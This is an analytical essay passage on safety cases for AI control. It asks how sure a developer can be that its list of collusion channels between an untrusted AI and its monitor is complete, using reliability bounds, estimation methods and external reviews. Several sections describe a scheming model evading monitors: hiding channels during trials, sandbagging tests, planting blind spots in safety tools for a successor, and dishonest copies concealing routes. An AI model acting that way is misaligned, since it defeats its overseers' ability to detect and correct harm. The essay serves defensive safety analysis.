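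Let *p* be the unknown probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen demand. An assessor has a doubt *x* that *p* is at most *y*, and is willing to say nothing more. The most pessimistic belief that fits this statement puts *p* exactly at *y* if the claim is true and at 1 if it is false. The probability of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

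This is the formula of Ord and colleagues with the probability of failure set to 1 whenever the argument is wrong.

For the software company, a demand could be an attempt to get a harmful change past the monitor. Suppose the analysis of the listed channels supports a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, and the only doubt is whether the list is complete.

| Doubt about the list (*x*) | Failure probability if the list is complete (*y*) | Worst case |
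|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% |
| 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.0% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

With *x* at 0.05 and *y* at 0.001, the worst case is 0.051. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt, *x*, so lowering *y* hardly helps, just as *c* dominates the opening formula for the monitor. Cutting *x* to 0.01 would reduce the worst case almost fivefold.

The reasoning at Sizewell is just as hard to justify under the bound. An assessor who claims 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident in that claim to treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. For a target like the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, the assessor's doubt would have to be below one in ten million, and it is hard to imagine what could give anyone that much confidence in a list of collusion channels.

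### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Almost no system would ever start operating under this standard. A developer who admits to a 5% doubt gets a worst case of at least 5%, whatever the system is. Bishop and colleagues concede that the bound is too conservative for practical use when it rests only on an assessor's prior beliefs.

The most obvious remedy is to assume that the probability of failure has a ceiling, *q*, even if the claim is wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) replaces the 1 in the formula with *q*, so the bound becomes (1 − *x*)*y* + *xq*. In the paper's example, the claim is one failure in a billion, the doubt is 1% and the ceiling is 1 in 1,000. The resulting bound is about 1 in 100,000, which is far below 1% but still 10,000 times the claimed figure. Almost all of it again comes from the doubt, so a stronger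 claim with the same doubt would not noticeably lower the risk in early operation.

One view is that carefully demonstrated safety claims, when wrong, are usually not very dangerously wrong. Strigini (2023) suggests studying the history of each type of system to learn how far to doubt such claims. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that expensive analyses of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". Aviation and nuclear power at least have a record to study. Lists of collusion channels have no comparable record, and a low ceiling on the risk from unlisted routes is harder to defend. A design fault in an aircraft may show up only in rare conditions, but an untrusted system that has found a working route can use it on every harmful change until somebody notices.

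Operating experience is the other remedy. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands, the worst-case probability that it fails on its first demand is about 5%. Bishop and colleagues calculate that after 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case probability for the next demand is below 0.09%, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. The calculation assumes that the 50 demands are typical of real use and that somebody would have noticed any failure. But an untrusted system may behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity, and successful collusion is by definition unreported by the monitor. Fifty days without a reported incident would therefore be much weaker evidence of safety for the company than 50 correct shutdowns would be for a reactor.

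Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a further reason to distrust very conservative sums. They used to add up the doubts about all the claims in an argument. With a 1% doubt about each of ten channels and a 5% doubt about the list, the total doubt could be as high as 15%. If the company split the ten channels into twenty and still had a 1% doubt about each, the total would rise to 25%, although the analysis had become more detailed. Bloomfield and Rushby now consider such sums "of limited utility" and use rules that depend on how the claims support one another. Under these rules, a weak side-claim still limits confidence. For instance, when a step turns a measurement into a useful claim, they multiply by the confidence in the side-claim. If a step over a list works the same way, the company can't be more confident in "no collusion" than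 it is in "the list is complete".

The objection is valid when the worst case is used as a forecast. A company with a 5% doubt shouldn't expect 5% of harmful changes to get through. But the bound is a good guide to what to work on over the next month, and a company that wants a lower figure has to justify a ceiling below 1.

### The reactor study and its critics

Nuclear engineers had this argument in the 1970s. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen, was the first attempt to calculate a nuclear reactor's overall accident risk from the failure rates of its parts. The analysts drew trees of how failures could combine, calculated the probability of each sequence and added up the results, so their total included only the sequences they had listed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one official, Hanauer, had wondered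 beforehand whether anyone should dare to try this "till we really know how". The study drew intense criticism for its data, calculations and comparisons with other risks.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues approved of the method but held that nobody can make such trees complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts can instead aim for reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions, but any total they calculate this way remains open to doubt about its completeness.

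In *Nuclear Reactors*, a television broadcast of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis said his group had no reason to think that the study overstated or understated the risk from reactors, but they were sure that it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". In January 1979 the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate.

The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, disagreed about the numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's results were most likely quite pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by less than a factor of four. Pessimistic assumptions about listed sequences can make up for some missing ones, but a limit on the total error also limits the risk from unlisted sequences. If the listed total was accurate, for example, the sequences the analysts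 missed could add less than three times that total. Defending the factor of four therefore requires an argument about sequences that are not in the trees.

The US NRC calls this problem completeness uncertainty. Its *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009, last revised in 2017) covers probabilistic risk assessments, the kind of calculation that Rasmussen's group pioneered. It distinguishes completeness uncertainty from uncertainty about a model's parameters and uncertainty about the choice of model. According to an earlier NRC draft, completeness uncertainty includes phenomena that nobody has recognised and known factors that analysts have no agreed way to calculate. To deal with it, the NRC recommends, among other things, a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

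An AI developer could make the same distinction today. It might class a route such as shared training as "known, but with no agreed method" and state a deliberately high figure for it in the safety case. The remedy, monitoring and correction, is harder to copy. It works for a reactor because a surprising fault usually leaves signs, and because valves and pumps don't adapt to what the inspectors have learned. In a control safety case, the unlisted route may be a way around the monitoring.

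### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have methods for estimating how much a sample has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed one during their wartime codebreaking. Suppose the company runs 400 trials in which it tells two AI systems to coordinate, and records which type of channel they use each time. Some types turn up dozens of times, and six turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next trial will show a new type is

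(number of types seen once) / (number of trials) = 6/400 = 1.5%.

If we set aside one of the 400 trials at random, its type is absent from the other 399 only when it is one of the six types that turned up once. The chance of that is 6 in 400. The next trial would be compared with 400 trials instead of 399, so its chance of showing a new type is about the same.

The estimate is rough, because another 400 trials could easily produce three types that appear only once, or ten, giving an estimate of 0.75% or 2.5%. It also depends on how the company sorts its channels. If it used only two very broad types, both would turn up many times and the estimate would be zero. If it counted every odd phrase as a separate type, most types would appear only once and the estimate would be close to 100%. So the company has to define its types before the trials, and they must be narrow enough that evidence about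 one member of a type is also evidence about the others.

Capture-recapture estimates the number of missing items. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has marks. Let two teams search for collusion channels separately. The first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The first team found 8 of the second team's 10, so it seems to find about 80% of the channels that exist. If 12 is 80% of the total, the total is

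12 × 10 / 8 = 15.

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 channels, so about one is missing.

The estimate assumes that the teams search independently and that every channel is about equally easy to find. Suppose there are really 45 channels, of which 15 are in the research literature and 30 require an idea that neither team has had. The teams could still find 12 and 10 channels, with 8 in common, and the formula would still give 15. Shared habits could lower the estimate further. If both teams used copies of the same AI model, they might find the same 12 channels, and the formula would give 12, with none missing. The estimate also doesn't measure the channels' capacity or danger, and the one missing channel could rank highest on both.

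### When an adversary chooses the route

Both methods assume that whatever produced the sample will also produce the next case. An adversary breaks this assumption by choosing.

A route that cooperative systems would stumble on in one trial out of 100,000 has about a 0.4% chance of appearing in 400 trials, so the company will almost certainly miss it. Missing it hardly matters for the Good-Turing estimate, because a route this rare adds only a thousandth of a percentage point to the chance of a surprise. But an untrusted system that knows the route, and knows that the company has blocked the others, can use it every time. The route's frequency in the trials therefore doesn't indicate how often such a system will use it. The risk depends on whether an unlisted route exists, whether the system can find it and how well it works.

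The systems being tested may also influence the sample. The estimate of 1.5% came from six types that each turned up once. If the systems recognised the purpose of the trials and kept to well-known channels, there might be no such types, and the estimate would fall to zero. More careful concealment would therefore make the company's list look more complete.

Capture-recapture fails for a similar reason. Ecologists who use it underestimate a fish population when some fish avoid nets. The error is more serious with an adversary, which looks for the routes that both teams missed, so the formula gives the least information about the channels that matter most. If the untrusted system, or a copy of it, helped with both searches, it could leave the same route off both lists.

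The estimates are still worth calculating because they can show that the list is clearly incomplete, as when cooperative trials keep producing new types or two teams' lists barely overlap. A good result makes it less likely that the company has missed an obvious channel, but it doesn't give a value for *u*.

### What AI documents do with the term

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), Collman, Rogero and Brewer complained that AI developers don't account for *u* at all. The essay appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series that represents its authors' own views. It covers the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None of the five companies stated what level of residual risk it would accept or described a process for estimating the risk from known and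 unknown pathways before and after safeguards.

Collman and colleagues compare the problem to walking through a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to get better at detecting mines, and has some way of not stepping on those they can't detect yet. The paper finds that most of the policies attempt the first, some make a start on the second, and the third is largely absent.

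Anthropic's policy came closest to claiming completeness, by committing the company to make a compelling case that no unevaluated threat posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that the same policy mentions highly persuasive models as a potential risk but leaves them out of its commitments, on the ground that nobody understands them well enough. They think a supported claim that the risk from persuasion is below some percentage would have been a valid reason to leave it out.

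They expect critics to attack any number a company publishes, and they welcome this because others can then see the company's belief and dispute it. This is a fair answer to the complaint that such numbers are guesses. They are far from neutral, since they believe disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. Companies have since revised some of these policies. But the omission they describe is easy to check in the texts, even for readers who reject their forecast.

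A safety case with a number in it can omit the term too. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, wrote a trial case for RobotCorp, a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss above $10 million. The case divides this target as follows:

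| Source of harm | Share of the target |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

The three shares add up to the whole target. Barrett and colleagues could defend this by pointing out that every harm either involves human malice or doesn't, so the top-level division covers every harm. The unlisted routes must then fit inside the three shares. But the scheming share covers two pathways, harm through the robots' code and harm through the agent's direct actions on company systems. The case assigns the full 1 in 40,000 to the code pathway and no number to the other. If the code pathway used its full allowance, nothing would be left for the direct-action pathway, which is listed, let alone for unlisted routes.

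Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their case is unfinished. They wrote it to try out a method, and it supports only a decision to keep investing in the project. They record in their table of defeaters that the 1 in 10,000 figure has no derivation and no confidence assessment. They also judge the case too immature for an assessment of residual doubt. Another open defeater challenges the side-claim that all residual risks have been identified, because using the agent may change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. Barrett and colleagues rate this doubt as high and as one that more evidence can't remove. They also compared the case with official British guidance on human insiders and found that it had left out the possibility that the agent might have a malign influence on employees.

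RobotCorp could allow for such routes by reserving part of the target for them. Suppose it reserved half, or 1 in 20,000, and put the chance that its list is incomplete at 5%. If the list is incomplete, the chance that an unlisted route leads to unacceptable harm within three months could then be no more than 1 in 1,000, because 0.05 × 0.001 is 1 in 20,000. To support that figure, the company would need safeguards that work whatever the route. The case already includes one, physical limits on the robots that code written by the agent can't override. Those limits could help keep a robot from injuring someone, but they would not stop the agent from losing the company $10 million.

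## What does a failed search for more channels prove?

Suppose the software company asks a team to look for collusion channels missing from its list, and the team finds none. The company now has some reason to think the list is complete. That reason is stronger the more likely the team was to find a missing channel if there was one.

### Updating on an empty result

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that an unlisted route exists. Let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds the route if it exists. The team can come back with nothing because there is no route, which has probability 1 − *p*, or because there is one and the team missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*). After a failed search, the probability that a route exists is therefore

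*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 30% and *d* is 70%, this is 0.09/0.79, or about 11%. If *d* is only 20%, it is 0.24/0.94, or about 26%. Both teams would write "we searched and found nothing" in the safety case, but the first search reduced the company's doubt by more than half and the second by about a seventh. Reducing it from 30% to 1% would require a detection rate of about 98%.

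It could also commission several searches. Three independent searches that each detect half of all routes would lower the chance of a missing route from 30% to 5% if they all found nothing. But some routes are harder to find than others, and a route that the first team missed is probably a hard one. Suppose each team finds easy routes 90% of the time and hard routes 10% of the time, and a missing route is equally likely to be either. Each search still has an average detection rate of 50%, but three failed searches now leave a 14% chance of a missing route. If there is one, it is most likely hard, and a fourth team of the same kind would probably miss it too.

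### How much do trained teams miss?

Researchers have rarely measured detection rates, because they can count what a team missed only if they know what was there to find. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen (2015), in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, addressed this problem by using a catalogue. The technique, called STRIDE, sorts threats to a software system into six categories, such as tampering and denial of service. Analysts draw a diagram of how data move through the system, then go through checklists for each type of element in the diagram.

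The participants were 57 final-year master's students in computer science, working in 14 teams. In the first two years of the study, ten teams analysed an online publishing system for newspapers. They had lectures on STRIDE, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish at home. On average, each team spent 25 hours. Two security experts then decided which threats in the catalogue applied to the system and counted how many each team had found.

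The last column below shows how a 30% chance that the list is missing one channel would change if a team with that detection rate searched for it and found nothing.

| Team | Threats found | Threats missed | Detection rate | Doubt after a failed search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 53 | 2 | 96% | 1.5% |
| Second best | 38 | 22 | 63% | 14% |
| Average of ten | 21 | 39 | 36% | 22% |
| Worst | 8 | 52 | 13% | 27% |

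Eight of the ten teams found less than 40% of the threats. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system with some security controls in place. They spent about three times as long and found 31% on average.

The teams don't seem to have known how much they had missed. They rated the steps of the method as easy or of normal difficulty, and the students also struck Scandariato and colleagues as overconfident when they discussed the results at the final exams. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, but teams that spent more hours did not. A company that judges a search by the team's confidence or hours worked could therefore easily mistake an average team for the best one.

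Professionals might do better than students, although these students had more training in threat modelling than was usual at Microsoft, where most practitioners had two hours or less. A bigger problem with applying the 36% to unknown channels is that the experts scored the students only on threats in the STRIDE catalogue, which the students had in front of them. The study therefore measured how thoroughly people apply a list. Finding a channel that is on nobody's list is presumably harder, so 36% seems too high an estimate for that task.

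Even a mediocre search that finds nothing is fairly good evidence that a list isn't missing many channels, but it is weak evidence that the list isn't missing just one. Suppose the company's list lacked ten channels and a team had an independent 36% chance of finding each. The team would miss all ten only about 1% of the time. If the list lacked only one, the team would miss it 64% of the time.

The company could estimate its team's detection rate by hiding ten channels in a copy of the system. If the team found seven, the 95% confidence interval for that rate would still run from about 35% to 93%. The estimate would also apply only to the kinds of channels that people at the company can already imagine, because someone has to think of a channel before hiding it.

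### Six reviewers and DeepMind's case

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their argument from inability has two steps. The first is that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning usable knowledge of itself and its surroundings, to cause severe harm. The second is that tests indicate the model lacks these capabilities. The first step assumes that every route to severe harm requires both capabilities, which is a completeness claim.

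Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the main claim at the start and could comment on a draft.

They found several paths to severe harm that require neither capability. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, a colleague approves the change, and under ordinary load the new settings bring down Google Cloud for hospitals and airlines. The agent only needs to be able to write code. In another, staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the systems well enough to step in, which could happen even with a well-intentioned model.

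DeepMind could fairly reply that these are accidents, while most of its paper is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. But the paper's main claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", is broader. The reviewers understood that DeepMind chose this wording deliberately, because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm anyway.

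Another of their findings also casts doubt on the narrower claim about scheming. A model might need less stealth and awareness of its own than the case assumes, because its deployment could supply part of what it lacks. The model could learn about its surroundings from prompts and stored memories, and a series of individually harmless actions could add up to a harmful one without triggering an alarm. DeepMind's tests mostly examined the model without this surrounding system.

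The reviewers also offered historical counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either case. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm, but the CrowdStrike case alone is enough to refute the premise.

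DeepMind's paper describes three threat models (sabotage of code, of research and of decisions), and the reviewers note that it does not argue that these are the only ones. It may not have needed to if DeepMind meant it as exploratory research. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had meant it that way or had used it to decide on a deployment, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision.

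This review shows that outsiders can find gaps with modest effort, though it can't give a detection rate because nobody knows how many pathways exist. Many of the six reviewers' concerns had already come up when they first read the case separately, and those with more experience in AI and safety engineering noticed more. A developer whose list has had no outside readers should therefore put little weight on its own staff being unable to think of anything to add.

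The reviewers advise others to each list pathways separately before comparing them with the developer's. A reviewer who starts from the developer's list tends to think of variations on it and miss the same things its authors missed. The reviewers did not fully follow this advice themselves, because they had read DeepMind's paper before starting their own analysis. Separate lists also allow a capture-recapture estimate of how many pathways both sides missed.

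One of the dangers they set aside for further investigation is close to collusion. Many copies of a model, each with limited permissions, might together have access to almost everything in a company's network. If the copies could communicate through shared resources, they could do things no single copy could. The review is dated 27 April 2026, a week after the first known time an OpenAI agent wrote a file to the shared package service.

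A failed search is also weaker evidence when the searchers have limited access. If a team can inspect only half of the places where a channel could be, and finds 70% of the channels there, its overall detection rate is 35%. Thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. The team will have access to training data, monitoring systems and staff, and will put in up to six times the effort that went into the DeepMind review. Apollo will also publish the questions it could not assess, which readers need to know to estimate *d*. Thezvi welcomes the arrangement but notes that it falls short of the employee-level access that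 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

### An adversary needs only one route

Reviewers have to find every unlisted route, because an untrusted system needs only one. Suppose they have a 70% chance of finding each unlisted route, independently of the others, and the company blocks every route they find. The table gives the chance that the untrusted system still has a working route.

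| Untrusted system's chance of finding each route | If one unlisted route exists | If ten exist |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 46% |
| 70% | 21% | 91% |

When there are ten routes to find, a system much worse at searching than the reviewers still succeeds almost half the time. Assuming independence slightly understates how well the reviewers do, because a route that is hard for them is probably also hard for a system of similar ability. This overlap is less reassuring if the system is more capable than they are. The first column of results also supports a design in which the two systems share very little, because needing only one route is a small advantage when few routes exist.

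The untrusted system may also know the list. If the company publishes it to attract more reviewers, a later model may read it during training and learn which routes to avoid. The DeepMind reviewers favour publishing the argument's structure, assumptions and limitations, but accept that a developer may have to share network layouts and the details of its monitors only with trusted reviewers. This compromise is sensible, but it does not hide the details from an AI system that works on the company's own code.

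Such a system might even create a route. In one of the reviewers' pathways, a model helps write safety tools and leaves small blind spots in them, such as a search pattern that skips certain folders. A more capable successor uses these blind spots months later. A search that ended before the model introduced them could not have found this route.

The untrusted system also has more time to search for channels than reviewers do. A review ends after a few months, but the system can keep searching for as long as it is deployed, possibly in thousands of copies.

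### Can AI systems join the search?

Developers can respond by using AI to search for channels too. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, AI can help defenders find and fix computer security weaknesses on a scale that was previously impossible. The same abilities help attackers, so the company thinks the defenders' present advantage may be temporary. To look for collusion channels, OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models try to reach agents that they should not be able to contact.

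A copy of the untrusted system can search for channels as capably as the adversary can, and perhaps no human team could. Many copies can also run for months. Honest copies would find most of the channels the untrusted system could find. But a control safety case has to allow for dishonest copies, which could search diligently, find a channel and not report it.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 30% chance that an unlisted route exists, and that an honest copy of the untrusted system would find such a route 90% of the time. A failed search would then reduce the 30% to 4%. If the company thinks the copy is only 50% likely to report what it finds, the detection rate drops to 45% and the chance of an unlisted route only falls to 19%. Even 19% is too optimistic, because the company needs the safety case for the situation in which the untrusted system wants to collude. A copy of it would then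 presumably keep quiet, so the detection rate would be close to zero and the failed search would prove almost nothing.

Hidden test channels can't show that the copy is honest, just as planted flaws can't show that a monitor is honest. The same doubt applies to DeepMind's tests, because a model might deliberately perform badly on them. The reviewers point out that such results set only a lower limit on what a model can do.

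When an AI system does report a route, engineers can test whether it works without having to trust the system. The company should therefore let AI systems search freely and add every confirmed route to its list, but base its estimate of *d* on searchers that have no reason to hide anything. These could be people, or older and simpler models that the company has better grounds for trusting, though they may be less skilled than the adversary. A model from another developer might be both skilled and less likely to protect the untrusted system, but it may share much of the same background.

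### A register of open doubts

Whatever the search finds, the doubt that a channel is missing will remain. The company can accept it as a residual risk, but then somebody has to keep track of it. *Defeater Cards* proposes a standard record for each doubt about a safety case. Its criteria come from a survey of 46 papers, which yielded 16 things that such a record should contain, grouped under six questions. For the company, the card might read:

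| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What is the doubt? | A collusion channel may be missing from the list |
| When did it arise? | At the design review, before the first deployment |
| Who examined it? | Four engineers and two outside reviewers, none of them experts on timing channels |
| Why does it matter? | One missing channel could make the monitor useless |
| Where does it apply? | Everything the untrusted system and the monitor can both affect or observe |
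| How is the company dealing with it? | Search completed, 7 of 10 planted channels found; residual risk accepted; reopen the question if either model changes |

A reader who learns from the third row that nobody on the team knew much about timing can assume a low detection rate for timing channels, even if the team did well overall. The register also covers doubts that the company has dismissed. When researchers discovered subliminal learning in 2025, a developer with such a register could have looked up every case in which it had dismissed training data as harmless, instead of relying on somebody to remember them.

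The idea is new, and its evidence so far consists of two case studies on physical systems controlled by software, such as small drones. Its developers leave wider tests, including tests with users, to future work. A register also doesn't reduce any risk by itself. A doubt can stay open in it for years if nobody estimates its risk or is responsible for resolving it. DeepMind was unusually open about the weak points in its paper, but the reviewers objected that the paper neither estimated the resulting risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

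### When does a failed search expire?

A search covers the system only as it was on the day the team looked. Suppose a search lowers the company's doubt that its list is complete from 30% to 11%, and each month of updates has a 2% chance of opening a new unlisted route. The doubt then rises to 18% after four months and returns to 30% after a year. If the search had a detection rate of 20%, it would lower the doubt only to 26%, and the doubt would return to 30% after three months.

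DeepMind's safety case was meant to hold for the tested model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers found this limit informal because DeepMind had not tied it to anything measurable. Their deeper objection was that a developer will be working to improve the same abilities its safety case assumes the model lacks, since planning, awareness of context and an understanding of what other people think all make a model more useful.

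An expiry date for the search result is easy to enforce, but the result may be out of date sooner, for example if the company gives the monitor a new tool the day after the search. The reviewers recommend stating in advance which events should reopen a case, such as a model update, a sudden gain in capability, a wider deployment or news of a new threat. For a list of collusion channels, these events should also include any change in what the two systems share and any report of a new type of channel elsewhere. The company would still need an expiry date, because an untrusted system could find a channel without any event the company would notice.
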